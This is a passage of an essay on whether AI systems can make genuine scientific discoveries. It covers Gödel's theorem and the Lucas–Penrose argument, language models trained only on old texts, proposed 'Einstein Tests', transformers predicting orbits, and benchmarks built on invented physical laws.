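Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about arithmetic. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F did contain a proof of G, a program could check it. F can reproduce the arithmetic of that check, so F would also prove that G has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G. F would then prove both G and its negation, making it inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

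To show that F cannot prove the negation of G either, Gödel needed a stronger assumption than consistency. Rosser removed the need for that assumption by using a slightly different statement.

The theorem applies to Lean if Lean's logic is consistent. It applies equally to mathematicians who accept only what follows from the usual axioms of set theory. It doesn't imply that famous open problems are unprovable. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with a proof that they never accept a false proof, but this guarantee depends on set theory, whose consistency people have to assume.

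### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem limits machines but not minds, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. In outline it runs:

1. Suppose a machine can match a human mathematician. Then some formal system F proves exactly those statements about whole numbers that the mathematician can establish.
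2. F is consistent, because the mathematician does not accept contradictions.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its statement G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step. So no machine can match the mathematician.

The fourth step is weak because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the mathematician must know that F is consistent to conclude that G is true. Since F describes everything the mathematician can establish, it might be as hard to survey as Alpöge's 17 million lines.

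Nobody has proved that human reasoning is consistent, and history gives some reason to doubt that it is. Gottlob Frege, one of the most careful logicians, based his account of arithmetic on axioms he considered laws of logic, but Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that his argument concerns only what they would accept on full reflection. But they would still have to know that their reflective judgements are consistent. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this assumption is itself the problem, because a reasoner who is certain of being sound runs into a contradiction even if we don't assume that the reasoner is a machine.

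Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He believed the first but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

Machines can also adopt new axioms. A program can add G to F, find the unprovable statement of the enlarged system, add that as well, and continue. In Lean, declaring a new axiom takes one line. Lucas replied that the program and its rule for adding axioms together form a larger system, which has its own unprovable statement. He was right, but a person who adds axioms by a fixed rule is in the same position. To do better, either would have to judge that a new axiom is true without deriving it from the old ones. Lean can't help with that because it doesn't check whether axioms are true. Gödel's theorem does not establish whether a language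 model could invent a worthwhile premise.

The reply that applies best to current AI is that a fallible learner is not a single formal system in the sense of the first step. A formal system could describe the computer that runs a language model, but it would prove statements like "the model prints this sentence", not the sentence itself. The model may print falsehoods and withdraw them, and its output may change after more training. Gödel's theorem does not prevent it from printing G and giving good reasons for believing it. Turing made this point in 1947, when he said that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent".

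The theorem does rule out a machine that lists every truth about whole numbers and never makes a mistake. This limit applies to a system that reports only what Lean has checked, because those results all follow from Lean's axioms, and to a mathematician who publishes only what follows from the same axioms.

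## Language models trained only on old texts

Gödel's theorem leaves open whether a language model could invent a worthwhile new premise. The most direct test is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the same discovery.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a well-known version of this experiment at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the journalist Zhang Jiaxin, he suggested training a model only on text from 1911 or earlier and testing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The theory explains gravity as a curvature of space and time rather than as a force.

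Ending the training text at 1906 would make the test harder than ending it at 1911. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) traces general relativity to Einstein's 1907 idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Einstein included the idea in a review article he was writing at the time, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could read it there. The model would still have to work out the rest of the theory, which took Einstein years, but it would not have to come up with the first step.

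David Benrimoh, David Harel and colleagues proposed a more general "Einstein Test" in May 2026. Developers would hand over their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts would then choose a past breakthrough, so nobody could prepare a system for a particular one. The committee would collect only what people knew before the breakthrough and tell the system which problems scientists faced at the time. A human team would supply the results of any experiment the system requested, provided that people could have done it at the time. To pass, the system would need to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or one that supersedes it.

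Describing the problems fairly is difficult because the committee knows which ones turned out to matter. Suppose physicists in 1900 had a thousand unexplained observations, and the committee mentions only the three that led to the breakthrough. There are about 166 million ways to pick three out of a thousand, so the choice alone gives the system about 27 bits of information. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against such a "guiding hand", but a system without guidance might spend all its time on the other 997 observations.

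### Talkie, a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest historical language model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Like the modern web, this collection over-represents some people's views, in this case those of people who could get published in English.

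For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from today's web. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did about equally well on basic tests of language and numbers.

The researchers also tested several such pairs of models on programming in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Each prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, and a model had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example.

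In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by copying the example and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but the model had 100 attempts and could also have found this one-symbol change by luck.

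Some later knowledge also got into the training text. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues used a program to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can still introduce later facts. This hardly affects the Python test, but in a test of relativity a single modern footnote could reveal the answer.

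A second problem is scanning errors. In controlled experiments, training a model on ordinary machine-read scans was only 30% as effective, per unit of computation, as training it on the same texts typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI scanning programs make fewer mistakes but tend to insert modern facts. So when talkie does worse than its twin, the cause may be scanning errors in its training texts rather than ideas those texts lack.

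Talkie also had to learn to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues made the first training examples from old books such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained talkie with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers, and finally on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the stage with the judge, the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in "listicles", the list-style articles common on the web. This is an unusually clear case of a model picking up a habit from its judge. The base model, which only continues text, doesn't have this problem. The researchers hope to use historical models as judges in future.

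Talkie may be more useful for studying what models inherit than for repeating Einstein's work. Nearly all modern language models learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models generated. Levine and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell which of the models' traits come from human language in general and which come from the web. Giving talkie and its twin the same syllogisms, for example, would show whether belief bias depends on modern text.

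### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, went further back and trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text from before 1900. To see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity, he gave it descriptions of physical phenomena that people could already observe.

One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster, while light of a higher frequency does. In 1905 Einstein explained this by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets, or quanta:

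greatest energy of an electron = *h* × frequency − energy needed to escape,

where *h* is a constant. If each packet carries 3 units of energy and escaping takes 2, an electron leaves with at most 1 unit, however bright the light. Packets of 4 units would leave it with 2.

Zhang Jiaxin reports that Hla's model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea, but the answer doesn't relate a pulse's energy to its frequency, so it doesn't predict how fast the electrons will move. The general idea was also available in old books, since Newton thought that light consists of particles.

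Among many replies, one may resemble the right answer by chance, and someone who knows that answer will notice it. To rule this out, a researcher could show physicists the replies alongside those of a model given scrambled descriptions, without telling them which were which.

Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. In a closed box accelerating through empty space, the floor rises to meet any object a passenger releases, so all objects seem to the passenger to fall equally fast, as they do on Earth. The thought experiment already contains Einstein's 1907 idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so a good answer would have shown that the model could develop the idea but not that it could come up with it.

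Most of the model's attempts failed anyway. According to Zhang Jiaxin, it could write plausibly about physics but was mostly imitating the old texts rather than understanding how the phenomena were related.

### What a small model can tell us

We can infer little about larger models from these failures. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several historical models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. It measures this in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter and a lower number means better prediction. Hla's model appears in the comparison as GPT-1900.

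| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.65 | 1.96 |

All four models predict later text less well, as expected if most of it was kept out of their training data. But the smaller models are also worse at predicting text from their own period. This comparison is rough because the periods differ, though the gaps are large. A difference of 0.3 bits per letter makes a correct sentence of 100 letters about a billion times less probable. A model that hasn't fully learned how people wrote in 1890 is unlikely to improve on the physics of that time.

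Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Hla's model has 3.3 billion weights and, judging by its file name, was trained on 22 billion tokens. On those figures, talkie took nearly 50 times as much computation to train as Hla's model. GPT-3, which was still poor at multi-step reasoning, took about 700 times as much.

A control experiment would make such failures more informative. Researchers could train a second model of the same size on text up to 1925, which discusses relativity at length, and ask it to explain the theory and solve simple problems with it. If that model also failed, researchers could not tell from the first model's failure whether it was able to go beyond its data.

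The supply of old text may limit this approach. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far below the current frontier, and less text survives from before 1911 than from before 1931. Reinforcement learning might close part of the gap, as it did for R1-Zero. Old examination papers, for instance, contain many problems whose answers a program could check.

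### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Old texts differ from modern ones in so many ways that it is hard to say why a model fails. A simulation gives researchers more control. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used one to study an earlier step in physics, from Kepler to Newton. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

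F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law also applies to tides and falling apples.

The researchers, who included Sendhil Mullainathan, trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It did so almost perfectly, even for systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. In the main test, they supplied two correct values for each new system, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. For example, a force of 8 at a distance of 1 should fall to 2 at a distance of 2.

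The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them, and repeated this for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which contains only one of the masses and leaves out the distance altogether. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

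The strange formulas show that the network's predictions followed no single law. They don't mean the network had a theory of gravity based on cosines, because the search program could use only a few operations, including sine and cosine, and had to produce some formula however erratic the predictions were.

The training data also did not favor Newton over Kepler. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse that Kepler's description was enough to predict. Newton's law does better when planets disturb each other's paths, and astronomers used it to find Neptune in 1846. In a related experiment, the researchers trained networks on moves in the board game Othello and then tested whether they could reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong but in a way that allowed the same legal moves, which suggests they had learned little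 beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer can learn a more Newtonian method if it sees only the most recent positions. A falling ball shows why this helps. Suppose its height after each second is 100, 95, 80 and 55 metres. Each height follows from the two before it:

next = 2 × current − previous − 10,

where the 10 comes from gravity. For a planet, the last term depends on its distance from the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate that term, while one that sees most of an orbit can just continue the curve. In the experiments, a short view of the past led the transformer to calculate forces, and a long view led it to fit ellipses.

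So the network's failure to find Newton's method was not a fixed limit of transformers. But the researchers who shortened the history it could use already knew from Newtonian mechanics that the next position depends only on the latest ones. They gave the network a valuable hint by building in this inductive bias. Newton had Kepler's and Galileo's results, but nobody gave him a comparable hint about the right answer. According to Zhang Jiaxin, Mullainathan suggests that researchers should judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as by their predictions. By that standard, a single law covering every solar system would be better than five laws for five samples, even if all of them predicted equally well.

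Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun and included ten correct force values without identifying them as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could have reproduced Newton's law. Training a model on an idea does not guarantee that it will apply the idea where it is relevant.

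### Whether language models can "jump"

Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity. He distinguishes between deduction, which applies a known rule, induction, which infers a rule from examples, and abduction, which proposes an explanation for a surprising fact. For example, if a river floods in dry weather, a possible explanation is that a dam burst upstream. Zhao and colleagues used the same three terms for Absolute Zero's programming tasks, but Zahavy uses abduction in a broader sense, taken from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

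In outline, his argument runs:

1. Einstein could not have found general relativity by induction, because almost no data contradicted Newton.
2. He could not have deduced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and the theory needed new ones.
3. He therefore needed abduction, and he managed it by imagining what a falling person would feel.
4. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot make this jump.

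The first premise is right about the measurements. Newton's theory fitted nearly all of them, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy concludes that a system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. That is true of a program fitted to planetary positions, but a language model learns from text, and by 1907 the text included two theories that conflicted. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, lets no influence travel faster than light. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could plausibly find contradictions of this kind in the scientific literature.

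There was also an unexplained coincidence. An object's inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it:

inertial mass × acceleration = gravitational mass × *g*,

where *g* is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to about one part in a billion. They therefore cancel, and all objects fall with the same acceleration. Newton's theory is compatible with this but gives no reason for it. Einstein had few errors to explain but did have a very precise clue.

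The second premise holds for any single set of axioms, but physicists often reach new axioms by reworking existing theories. Zahavy counts one such step, modelling a theory of gravity on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, as deduction. He also accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final theory. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption and lost two years. Zahavy thinks an AI could find such mistakes by trying different subsets of the axioms. He lists seven principles that Einstein had by then, so there are only 128 subsets to try, though thinking of the principles in the first place is much harder.

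For the third premise, Zahavy relies largely on Einstein's own account of his thinking, in which words seemed to play no part. People's accounts of their own thinking are not very reliable, as the shoppers who explained their choice of identical stockings showed. Even if Einstein did think in pictures, the central argument can be put in words. If a falling person and a dropped stone both accelerate at *g*, the stone's acceleration relative to the person is *g* − *g* = 0, so it floats beside them as if there were no gravity. A model trained only on text could write that sentence, but whether it would recognize its importance is an open question.

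The fourth premise depends on what counts as abduction. Peirce's term covers both guessing at a familiar kind of cause, such as a burst dam, and inventing a new kind of cause, which is different. Language models do something similar to the first whenever they diagnose a fault in a program.

Zahavy accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must guess a hidden rule from a few examples, tests part of the ability, but he objects that it leaves out active experimentation. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version, a result that the ARC Prize Foundation verified. The newer ARC-AGI-3 does require experimentation, because a system has to explore small games without instructions. The best score on that version rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, achieved by GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's standard set-up. Finding the rule of a small game is far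 from finding a new theory of gravity, but these results make Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" look too strong.

As a remedy, he proposes a world model, a simulation in which an AI can act and observe the results, for example by cutting an elevator's cable. This could help a system notice that objects float in free fall. But a simulation learned from ordinary video would have the same shortage of data that he describes. Einstein used the elevator to argue that light bends in a gravitational field, as general relativity predicts. Light crosses an elevator three metres wide in about ten billionths of a second, and in that time it falls by less than the width of a proton. No video would show this, so the system would still have to work out by reasoning that light bends.

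### Invented laws of physics

Historical models are too weak to test these arguments fairly, and the strongest models were trained on texts about relativity. Researchers have tried two ways around this. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues reword known discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but a model may still recognise the reworded discovery. Others invent worlds with different laws, so that no textbook contains the answer.

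Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lists of 10 to 12 everyday observations from three imaginary worlds with different physical laws. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as somebody pulls it and stops when they let go. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. In the third, Decay World, everything measurable shrinks by 1% a second. The models had to find the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases, without using words such as "energy" or "friction".

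Each model had five trials per world. Together they passed 6 of 15 in each of the first two worlds and none in the third. In the first world, Gemini often went back to the real law, in which force produces acceleration. In Aristotle's world, Claude failed one trial partly for calling objects "denser", a modern concept.

In 60 numerical predictions about Decay World, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but they got the amount wrong 23 times. Most often, after stating the unfamiliar rule in words, they calculated with familiar physics, assuming that energy was what decayed and working out everything else from it. For example, if a pendulum swings 10 centimetres to each side and the swing itself shrinks by 1% a second, it will be 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. But a pendulum's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the energy shrinks by 1% a second, the swing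 will still be about 6 centimetres.

This mistake looks inherited from textbooks, though people who have studied physics might make it too, and Zhang did not test any. Strict marking also lowered the pass rates. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Counting only the physics, the three models passed 9 of 15 trials. With five trials per model, the differences between the models are uncertain. Two of the three companies whose models took the test also supplied the models that graded it, although Zhang checked disputed cases by hand.

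*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) lets models choose their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. In some worlds, gravity changes over time or weakens with distance in an unfamiliar way. A model proposes several rounds of experiments, receives the paths of the moving objects, and then submits an explanation and a program that implements the law. The best of eleven models passed only half the worlds. The models consistently failed when they had to discover something hidden, such as invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. This supports a narrower version of Zahavy's claim, since inferring an unseen cause from its effects is a standard example of abduction.

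In both studies, the models were told that they were looking for laws. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint. Their models could move objects and build tools in a simulated world, but they were given no research task and were not told that its physics was unusual. A model might observe heavier objects falling more slowly, for example, and would have to test this without being prompted. The models left some anomalies uninvestigated and only partly identified the altered laws.

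Hla, through prompts, and the committee in the Einstein Test partly choose what the machine investigates. A system that learns from its own experiments, as Silver and Sutton propose, would get more practice at making that choice than one that only reads.

### What rediscovering relativity would prove

If a model trained only on text from before 1907 produced general relativity, and nobody found a leak of later knowledge, the result would refute the claim that a language model can only repeat or average what people have already written. One success would be enough, even after many failures, as long as the model or a procedure fixed in advance picked out the right theory. If a person searched through a million candidate theories and recognised Einstein's, that person would have made part of the discovery.

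The criticism that the model had only recombined human ideas would also apply to Einstein, who needed Grossmann's help to learn the geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had worked out in the 19th century. The same is true of the AI that refuted Erdős's conjecture with tools that number theorists already knew. If this kind of recombination doesn't count as going beyond one's sources, then few people have gone beyond theirs.

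The test is less suited to finding out whether a machine can think in ways that people do not. A model passes by reaching an idea that people reached next, so the test favors models that think most like people. Suppose a model trained on old text proposed a theory of gravity that agreed with every measurement possible in 1915 but was not equivalent to Einstein's. A committee might well fail it, although nobody in 1915 could have said which theory was better.

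Benrimoh and colleagues also propose a forward-looking version, in which a system receives all current knowledge and has to make a new breakthrough. The training data can't contain a discovery that nobody has made, and the system's answer doesn't have to match a human one. But people would have to judge the new theory without a known answer to check it against, and that can take years. Astronomers first measured the bending of starlight by the sun in 1919, four years after Einstein finished his general theory of relativity.
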